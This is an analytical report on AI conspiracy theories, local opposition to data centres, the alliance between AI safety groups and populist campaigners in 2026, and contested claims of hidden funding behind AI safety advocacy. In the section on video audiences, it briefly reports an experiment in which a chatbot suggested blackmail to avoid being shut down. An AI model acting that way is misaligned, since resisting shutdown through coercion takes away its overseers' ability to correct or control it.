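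Some people go further and see cameras, digital identity, vaccine records and data centres as parts of a single plan to make people obey. At a zoning meeting in Granbury, Texas, in April 2026, Matt Long, a county development commissioner, likened the planned data centres to a spiritual abomination. He told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "they're going to track our money" and that people would have to "stay in line socially". The fear has some basis in what powerful people have said openly. In September 2024, Ellison told financial analysts that citizens would be on their best behaviour because AI would help to record and report on them constantly. But one executive's prediction doesn't show that anyone is coordinating the separate systems.

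Even when a government introduces digital identity openly, opponents can reasonably argue that linking many services to one identifier would make tracking easier. Their objection becomes a conspiracy theory if they claim, without evidence, that the promised convenience is a cover story and the real aim is control.

People in these examples fear that AI will work exactly as its owners want. This fear of tyranny can overlap with AI catastrophe concern if somebody argues that AI could let a small group permanently disempower everyone else, but licence-plate cameras and smart glasses fall far short of that kind of power.

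### Transhumanism, the Great Reset and the end times

Opponents of a supposed global elite come closest to talking about AI catastrophe. Before the current AI boom, many of them objected to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Many also believed in a plot called the "Great Reset". The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, publicly launched a programme of that name in 2020 for economic recovery after the pandemic. Believers in the conspiracy theory claim the programme is a cover for abolishing private property and personal freedom.

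In 2025 the leaders of AI companies spoke openly about machines more intelligent than people, and about the "singularity", the point at which AI improves itself too fast for anyone to control. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, responded on the podcast *War Room*. Salon reported that he called Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman "horsemen of the apocalypse". He accused them of irresponsibly pursuing eternal life, money and power, and concluded that "it must be stopped".

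Bannon's charge sounds like a conspiracy theory, but it mostly lacks the secrecy because he is complaining about what the companies' leaders say in public. He guesses at their motives and assumes the worst, but he calls them irresponsible rather than accusing them of planning mass murder. Musk had used similar religious language in 2014, warning that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Bannon also had a political reason to attack Musk, his rival for influence over Trump.

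Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book about transhumanism and AI, described to Salon a range of views on the technology. He put Alex Jones, the InfoWars founder best known for falsely calling the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax, on the fringe, as someone who takes the singularity "entirely too seriously". He placed mainstream conservatives who know or care little about the technology at the other end, and many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims with "enormous apprehension" in between. Allen did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally, but when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, Allen thought he meant it more literally than Allen would himself.

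These differences affect what would reassure each person. Better safety testing might reassure somebody who uses the apocalypse as a figure of speech. Somebody who considers a machine with superhuman intelligence blasphemous would object just as much to a safe one. A person who thinks prophecy has already settled the outcome may see no use in regulation.

Older anti-elite campaigns have also taken up AI. Tom DeWeese spent years attacking Agenda 21, a non-binding United Nations plan for sustainable development, as a scheme to take away private property. His article *Warning! AI Data Center Promoters Are Lying to Stop Our Opposition!* (DeWeese, 2026) again presents a defence of private property, along with personal choice, as the reason to fight data centres. It appeared in *The New American*, a magazine whose website still has a section on the Oklahoma City bombing, the subject of Keeley's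 example of a conspiracy theory that kept growing.

The language in such outlets can suggest a plot without describing one. In *APC Call to Action*, Rasley writes that "the forces behind the data centers are in a panic to stop us" and will tell any lie to do so. These forces could be a hidden conspiracy or just developers and their lobbyists. *The New American* has also rejected a theory of secret influence. In *Data Center Gaslighting*, Dragu (2026) objects to the suggestion that opponents of data centers are doing the bidding of foreign actors and left-wing billionaires. Independent researchers told Michigan Public, in *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), that they had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort.

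### Data centres, where the groups meet their neighbours

Far more people oppose local data centres than belong to any of these communities. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building one in their local area, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Fewer, 53%, opposed a local nuclear power plant. Other polls found different levels of opposition, but it rose sharply in the two that repeated their question.

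| Poll | Date in 2026 | Place | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | Local area | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Local area | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Local area | 61% |
| POLITICO | January | Within three miles of home | 28% |
| POLITICO | October | Within three miles of home | 50% |

The last two rows come from POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Some of the gap between the Gallup and Annenberg results probably comes from the answer options, since a quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, while nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side.

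On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). In a CBS News exit poll that Lundry cites, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community.

Opposition to local data centres is so widespread that strong conspiracy believers can only be a minority of the opponents. They made up about 19% of adults in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, so even if all of them were opposed, they would be only about 27% of the opponents in Gallup's poll.

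Opponents of data centres give mostly practical reasons. When Gallup asked them to explain in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself. A poll that OpenAI paid for, which Lundry also describes, found a similar order. When asked what worried them about data centres, 23% of voters chose electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. "AI harms" could mean lost jobs, surveillance or extinction, so the share thinking of catastrophe must be smaller than 15%, unless some people who chose another worry also had it in mind.

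In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) used an AI model to sort discussions of data centres at 1,707 local government meetings by topic. Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities came up most, each in roughly 25% to 40% of the discussions. Noise and traffic came up in 10% to 15%. The study cannot show how often residents talked about AI risk or surveillance, because its list of topics had no category for either. It also grouped "electromagnetic concerns", which might include fears like those about 5G, with fire and hazardous waste under safety.

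The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, challenges the view that the dispute is about local costs. It describes an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants, and concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by their view of the whole AI industry. The Annenberg results only partly fit this conclusion. Opposition rose by 12 points in about four months while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed, and heavy AI users opposed local data centres almost as often as people who never used AI (60% against 64%).

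Distrust of the companies would help reconcile these findings, because a person can find a chatbot useful and still resent the firm that built it. In a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters, 67% cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centres and 59% said the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations (Fortune, 2026). In the poll that OpenAI paid for, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who named the facilities. These answers suggest an anti-establishment orientation, meaning distrust of those in power regardless of party. Conspiracy movements share that distrust, but people can also develop it by watching their council approve a project they oppose.

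In rural Texas, opposition to data centres has brought different groups together. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes longtime Republican voters in Leon County setting aside their usual support for free markets to fight data centres. One resident asked the county commissioners to consider the cost to taxpayers, the environmental and safety risks, and the loss of "what makes this place home". In Granbury, Long, who fears tracking and cites the Book of Revelation, hugged "liberal white women" after a meeting because they were on the same side. Clayton Tucker, a Democrat running for state agriculture commissioner, became involved because of concerns about water. Becca Edwards, a minister with the interfaith group Texas Impact, also opposes data centres on religious grounds, but her argument is about caring for creation and ensuring people have water and energy.

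These people can win a zoning vote together without agreeing on what AI is or who is behind it. But stories can spread between groups that campaign together. GatherGov, a company that analyses local government meetings, studied 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centres and found that opponents in different places rely on the same cases, whose details "change in transit". A true story about one town's water can become inaccurate this way without anyone inventing a conspiracy.

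Stories about undrinkable water and families losing their homes may pose a greater danger of violence than conspiracy theories. The Soufan Center's analysts think these stories are the most likely to radicalise people. In its year of monitoring, the center found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the total. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure.

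## Why did AI safety groups ally with populist campaigners?

AI safety groups allied with populist campaigners mainly because they had decided that persuading experts and officials was not enough. Many Americans distrusted AI companies, populist broadcasters reached some of those people, and the party in power seemed more likely to listen to its own supporters than to scientists. The main texts the allies signed together contain ordinary policy demands and no conspiracy theories, but some remarks made around those texts come closer to conspiracy theories.

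### From experts to the public

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to get elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also worked with insiders at first. Its 2017 conference produced 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. By 2026 these men headed rival AI companies. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, said in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that only the US government or "the overall mass of humanity" could have restrained such companies, and that the government was now backing them.

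Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. They wrote that lobbyists and officials settle issues the public cares little about, and that in the United States both groups favoured faster AI development. Campaigners therefore needed public pressure, but Trippenbach and colleagues doubted that warnings of extinction would create it. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

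This method only ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die" and finds that they want to hear more. But getting strangers interested is easier than getting them to sign a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people who distrust institutions tend to see AI as one more force making their lives less secure, and recommended building on that grievance. Steve Bannon already had an audience of this kind. According to Hadas Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, Bannon encouraged Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for his *War Room* podcast, to go on the road because he thought Allen would appeal to working-class and lower-middle-class Americans.

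Safety groups also started paying to reach people. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. In February 2026 it launched an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid a YouTube creator to collaborate on a video that got 1.6 million views. All the videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. In July, Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

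Large audiences can reward exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one of his videos about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views.

### The October statement and the New Orleans declaration

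The alliance became public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signers called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with the signatures of Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, alongside those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. By the institute's next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, almost 65,000 people had signed.

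The statement accuses nobody, so it contains no conspiracy claim, but the institute publicized it less carefully. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, its president Max Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll released with the statement had found that 5% supported the existing lack of regulation, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. Asked more directly, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

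In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including union representatives, church leaders, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. Nguyen reports that guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in, and that the list of participants is still private. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry, because companies tend to dominate such meetings. Every position in the resulting text had the support of at least 94% of those present. The institute published the outcome and the names of its endorsers, though a secret meeting to plan a political campaign may sound like the start of a conspiracy theory.

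*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released on 4 March, sets out 33 principles. It repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence and adds demands for off-switches for powerful systems, independent oversight, safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI-generated content and a ban on legal personhood for AI. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Early endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. More than 900 individuals have now signed, among them Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft.

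The declaration comes closest to a conspiracy claim in a preamble sentence about an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity, but this describes open advocacy. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the declaration ends with a link to "The Merge", a post on Altman's blog, apparently as evidence.

An AI safety group published a press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), in which Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". He attributed a shared, harmful aim to two powerful groups, and the release offers no evidence that the government has one. The accusation falls short of a conspiracy theory because Toscano did not call the project secret.

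### Humans First and the letter to Trump

Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Allen told the AI news site Transformer that he and the center's leaders began discussing a new group in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 two of the center's staff registered the company that became Humans First, and the center lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The group launched in March as a nonpartisan organisation, with Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, leading its left wing and Amy Kremer leading its right wing.

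Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but did not take part in the attack. She had promoted the false theory that Obama was born outside the United States and denied the result of the 2020 election. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her because she could inspire people to act and knew how to handle the media. In this clear case of organisational overlap, people in AI safety recruited a campaigner who had spread conspiracy theories, but for her other skills.

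Humans First was nonpartisan for about a month. In March, nearly 75 people met in a New York church to discuss AI, and organisers asked politicians to refuse money from the large AI companies. In April, the group became conservative, with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and right work in "completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). According to Transformer, attacks from other conservatives also seem to have been a major reason for the change. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

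When she announced the change, Kremer said that the billionaires now building AI were the same people who had removed Trump from their platforms and "silenced anyone who questioned the COVID narrative". Some social media companies did suspend Trump and delete posts about COVID-19, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not run any of those platforms. Her remark encouraged people who already resented social media companies to extend that resentment to the whole AI industry.

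In May, Humans First sent Trump a letter in which more than 60 of his allies asked him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before release. They compared these systems to nuclear technology and aviation (Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* quotes the main passages). Around three dozen church leaders signed, as did Bannon, Steinhauser, Toscano and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The signers complained about "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability". Their language is populist, but they are accusing these elites of recklessness, and many AI safety researchers support the remedy they proposed.

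### The case for alliance

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could have lobbied for child safety by itself, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and political opponents joined in. McCoy argued that people who disagree about everything else can have those fights later, and "not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films (NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*).

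However, a broad alliance may agree on very little. On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders shared a stage at a Future of Life Institute event in Washington. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the entire American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. They could still support the same rules for testing American models. A ban on superintelligence would be harder for them to agree on, because it would do little good if another country went ahead.

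Another argument for the alliance is that it offered access to the governing party. When Humans First started, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Kremer's loyalty to Trump was hard to question. Some people close to Trump were also potential allies. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) describes populist, national security and pro-family factions that all opposed the faction pushing for faster AI development.

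This access has not yet won the allies their main demand. Trump's June 2026 order on testing advanced models kept participation voluntary and ruled out its use to create a mandatory licence, according to Lawfare. It is hard to know what the letter added, because the Commerce Department had already reached testing agreements with AI companies that year. Supporters could still count voluntary testing as progress under an administration that had favoured light regulation.

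Alliances might also keep AI safety from becoming one party's cause. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Transformer, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so a campaign led only by progressives could lose a lot of potential support. The early split in Humans First makes this harder. Kremer defends the split by arguing that people follow leaders they trust, and that formal ties to the other side destroy that trust. Two partisan groups with the same demand could do better than one group that neither side trusts. But by August McCoy had left and the left-wing group was still not fully separate, while the conservative one was organising protests.

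Populist allies such as Kremer and Bannon, who are willing to propose measures that would hurt AI companies, could also make the safety movement more independent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

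### The case against alliance

Safety groups that draw on populist distrust may find that it also extends to the government they want to regulate AI. In a June 2026 Pew survey that Hadas Gold cites, 61% of Republicans were not confident that the government could regulate AI effectively. In March, Allen told several hundred people at a Dallas megachurch that the "tech elite" aimed to replace God with a "religion of AI". Someone who believes that has little reason to be reassured when a model passes a safety test. The best evidence that populists can still support government regulation is the May letter, in which people who made their names attacking the federal government asked it to approve or block private companies' products.

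Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of an industry-backed political committee, objects to the allies' methods. He told Transformer that nobody is better than Kremer at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes". Transformer's account of a July protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, does not match his description. More than 30 people of varied political views stood in heavy rain with signs, and most of those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

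Safety groups can also lose control of the message. In June, Humans First announced a national day of protest against data centres. The group's website listed the dangers of data centres as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The list did not include loss of control over AI, though Kremer's announcement mentioned "dangerous AI systems". By October the group was promoting an "America First AI Policy" with export controls and visa restrictions, according to Ashley Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026).

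Trippenbach and colleagues would see some of this as useful, because they expect everyday worries to create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. That works for rules on AI models but less well for rules on data centres, since a company that loses a zoning vote over noise can train the same model elsewhere.

Finally, each new ally can drive others away. The newsletter Spitfire News made this argument from the left after attending the New York meeting. Nearly everyone there was worried about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported a Florida bill that would probably require age checks, which can mean uploading identity documents. Allen dismissed the backlash against age verification laws when the newsletter asked him about it. Spitfire News also warned that Republicans would decide how to enforce any law that progressives helped to pass. Supporters of the alliance can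 cite the declaration's demands for privacy and free speech, but these would not bind the officials who enforce such a law.

Critics on the right think the alliance is a disguise. Many of them object to effective altruism, a movement to do the most good through evidence and reasoning. Its donors fund much AI safety work, including the Center for AI Safety. In March, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay in which Jordan Schachtel accused effective altruists of astroturfing, which means presenting an organised, funded campaign as a popular one. Kremer replied that she had barely heard of effective altruism and was "not for sale". Her appointment as chair did not win these critics over, and some free-market conservatives also disliked her history of populist protest.

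Before the New Jersey protest, some progressives emailed Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, to say they were worried about Humans First's conservative ties. Spaziani, who has no loyalty to either party, went ahead with the protest. That day, Spaziani learned from a journalist about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally.

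## Which claims of a hidden campaign behind AI safety are true?

Four claims about the people who warn of AI risk are often repeated: that effective altruist donors built a fake popular movement, that a left-wing network runs the conservative revolt, that China funds opponents of data centres, and that AI companies spread fear to win rules that shut out competitors. Each starts from something true and goes further than the evidence. The money and personal connections are mostly real, but the accusers are guessing about who is in control or what those people secretly want.

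### Donors and the "fake" movement

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the first claim at length. It calls Humans First, which staff of the Center for AI Safety set up, "a censorship vehicle" disguised as a popular uprising. It claims that effective altruists wanted power over what AI systems may write and, knowing that conservatives distrusted them, recruited conservatives to speak for them.

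Much of the funding story is accurate. Coefficient Giving, a foundation rooted in effective altruism and formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, and The Dossier puts the total above $12 million. The center then lent money to Humans First. In the summer of 2026 Amy Kremer, the group's chair, said Humans First had not repaid the loan and declined to disclose the amount. The group did not answer Transformer's question about other funders.

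The Dossier also reports that the founders' names were missing from the group's website, and that its early Instagram posts showed almost only staff of allied organisations. If so, "astroturfing" is a fair word for the launch, because a few professionals were presenting themselves as a movement of "everyday people".

The word poorly describes the public's worry about AI, which was already widespread in 2025, before Humans First existed. Even The Dossier concedes that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck may have come to their views honestly, and says the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." In Kenilworth, New Jersey, residents had been fighting the data centre at council meetings before the protest there. Logan Dobson, of the political consultancy Targeted Victory, claimed that the protesters in one of the group's photos were AI-generated, but Transformer reports that this was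 apparently wrong.

The censorship charge rests on the donors' politics and on a suspicion that "safety" can mean anything. In its May letter to Trump, the group asked for government testing and approval of potentially dangerous models. A government could abuse that power to control what chatbots write, which is a reasonable objection to the proposal but does not show that the donors aimed at censorship.

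The critics have wealthy backers of their own. Jordan Schachtel, who has made the astroturfing charge, advises Innovation Council Action. The group is part of what Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes as a pro-Trump spending effort on AI. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes many AI rules, has received money from the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

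### The left-wing network

In July 2026, Curtis (2026) made the second claim in a headline, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Berrien gives the most specific evidence for it in *Fake MAGA?*. One Humans First organiser had spent years with the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, and another had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, also found from the privacy policy on Humans First's website that the group used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes.

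These facts are probably all correct, but they have a simpler explanation. Humans First began with a left wing and a right wing, and it hired people from the left to run the left wing. Berrien treats the group's description of itself as nonpartisan as a retreat from its conservative branding, but the nonpartisan period came first. The staff it hired after adopting the conservative branding are clearly not leftists. Its Texas director, Cathy Latham, signed a certificate falsely stating that Trump had won Georgia in 2020, and several advisers worked on Trump's campaigns or in his first administration.

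The choice of software is weak evidence of who gives the orders. No network of organisers could explain why 62% of Republicans told exit pollsters in November that they opposed a data centre in their community.

Berrien mentions a second group, Say NO to Data Centers, that Democratic operatives allegedly use to turn local anger into votes. Parties often do this, and Berrien calls the effort "openly stated", so it is a poor example of a hidden network.

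### China and the data centres

The third claim is popular among people who invest in AI. In June 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, described how it had spread that spring. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker, a fund manager, told the technology investors who host the *All-In* podcast that there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. By early June the chairman of the House energy committee had asked the FBI for a briefing.

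Most of the people they accuse are neighbours worried about water and electricity, not AI safety researchers. The link to AI safety comes mainly from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It opens by describing a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in April. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, have ties to the Chinese government, and the institute calls the event the culmination of an influence campaign. But both men spoke in public, and Chinese officials would have to take part in any agreement to limit AI worldwide.

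The institute, which mainly promotes cryptocurrency, combines several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the record supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state media | They publish stories under their own names about data centres raising electricity bills | Whether the stories changed anyone's mind |
| Neville Roy Singham, a US businessman in Shanghai | He funds US groups that echo Chinese positions; one of them, CodePink, campaigns against data centres | Whether Beijing directs him, and whether his money reaches local opponents |
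| Swiss and British foundations | They fund some of the groups that asked for a national moratorium on data centres | Whether the grants were for that work |

The institute writes that "none of this is hidden", and its best evidence does come from public records. When it wrote in May, nobody had charged any group in Singham's network with acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The foundation money isn't Chinese. The American Energy Institute counted $39 million from foreign donors, most of them Swiss, British or Danish, to 12 groups that oppose data centres. Its chief executive, Jason Isaac, nevertheless told Columbia Gorge News that "foreign-aligned interests" were working to slow American AI.

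Some of the links are very weak. The Bitcoin Policy Institute treats the timing of Sanders's moratorium bill, 107 days after a letter from more than 230 organisations, as a sign of coordination, but ordinary lobbying would look the same. Garry's List's *The campaign to kill American AI runs through San Francisco* emphasises that two left-wing groups share a building, but concedes that no direct funding from Singham to one of them has been found. In *‘No Kings’ Network Exposed As Major Force Behind Data Center, Flock Opposition*, Berkemeyer combines the second and third claims by linking the organisers of anti-Trump protests to Singham, and both to the fight against data centres.

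There was also a real covert operation. In June, OpenAI said it had banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm with provincial government clients, that had posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. Few people noticed the posts, and Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said that "the debate existed already". OpenAI builds data centres and would benefit from showing that its opponents were foreign agents, so its finding that the operation failed is more convincing than if it had come from one of those opponents.

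Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, later found Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts amplifying the dispute. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found that most of Alethea's examples were reposts of American journalism, such as thermal images of data centres that PBS had broadcast. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact, though it warned in its analysis of "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition".

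Foreign governments do take part in the argument, mostly by repeating what Americans have already written. There is still no evidence that China pays local opponents of data centres. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign campaigns at Clemson University, could not rule out secret payments but saw no need for them, because the people complaining are "real people with real passions".

### Kevin O'Leary's "two cells"

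The most detailed accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*. He was promoting Stratos, a data centre complex planned for 40,000 acres near the Great Salt Lake in Utah. On 4 May 2026, after protesters shouted "Shame!" at a packed meeting, the Box Elder County commissioners left the room and approved the project by virtual vote.

A week later O'Leary told Maria Bartiromo on Fox Business that his team had traced a surge of hostile comments through internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that advises Democratic candidates. He also named people, including Josh Kanter, Gabrielle Finlayson and Taylor Knuth. According to a later lawsuit, he made similar statements in at least ten media appearances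 by 3 June, called them "irrefutable fact" and said he had given evidence to law enforcement.

The people O'Leary named were an unlikely choice. *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, Finlayson had appeared in one video about the project and Kanter had made no public statement about it. Knuth had left the Alliance in April. The Alliance's communications director said O'Leary had also spoken of millions of dollars from China. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to the previous ten years.

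On 25 June O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that the two groups or the three people "are funded by China or the Chinese Communist Party". The plaintiffs allege that he did so only after they sent him a legal demand, according to KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026). His correction covered only funding, although he had called them agents. Bartiromo apologised on air the next day and said Fox knew of no evidence for the claims.

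Kanter, Finlayson and their organisations sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation in federal court on 15 July. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said he looked forward to uncovering the facts about a "misinformation campaign" against the data centre. Fox said it had corrected the record on every programme involved. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reports that Knuth filed a separate suit on 14 October and said job leads had dried up after the broadcasts.

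The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the first suit on the grounds that O'Leary was stating an opinion. One interview gives this argument some support. According to Moneywise, he said "These are proxies for the Chinese government, is my argument", and invited the groups to defend themselves. But American courts can still find an opinion defamatory if it implies facts that someone can prove false, and O'Leary's phrase "irrefutable fact" makes his claim harder to treat as opinion. *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as fact* (Banta, 2026) describes a further argument, that reasonable viewers would not have believed him. But at least one Utah state senator shared the claim and later apologised, saying "I was duped."

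After the accusation, O'Leary still halved the planned site to 20,000 acres, and the state senate president, a leading supporter of the project, lost his seat in the June primary.

### Fear as a business strategy

The fourth claim is harder to settle because the companies could gain from regulation and outsiders can't see their motives. Its best-known advocate is David Sacks, who as the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. The economic logic is sound, because a rule that costs every developer $10 million a year is a small expense for Anthropic and could close a start-up.

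Anthropic has spent money in support of regulation. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a quarter of the $80 million the group had raised by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Moskovitz, whose foundation pays for much AI safety work, has also invested in Anthropic. These are conflicts of interest worth weighing.

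However, the industry does not behave as if it had a common plan. Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposite sides of the fight at the same time. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, also places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it spares the start-ups that, according to the theory, Anthropic wants to crush. A rule that required every small developer to buy an expensive licence would fit the theory much better.

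In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, admits that companies often lie, that many safety researchers work for them and that billionaires finance the research. But it argues that many of those raising the alarm are scientists with nothing to gain, and that the companies said almost nothing about the risks until May 2023. The argument about scientists is stronger than the one about companies, because Elon Musk was warning about AI in 2014, a year before he helped to found OpenAI, and the companies' leaders now talk about danger constantly.

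In September 2026 Trump offered a different theory, calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asking why the industry's leaders would want rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right that the rules would ruin them, the companies are not seeking regulation for profit.

### The slowdown lawsuit

That same month, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their case. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They trace it to a July statement in which senior employees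 of several laboratories described the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs, who filed on 18 September and want to represent subscribers nationwide, accept that any company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said the work did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks the danger is real. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

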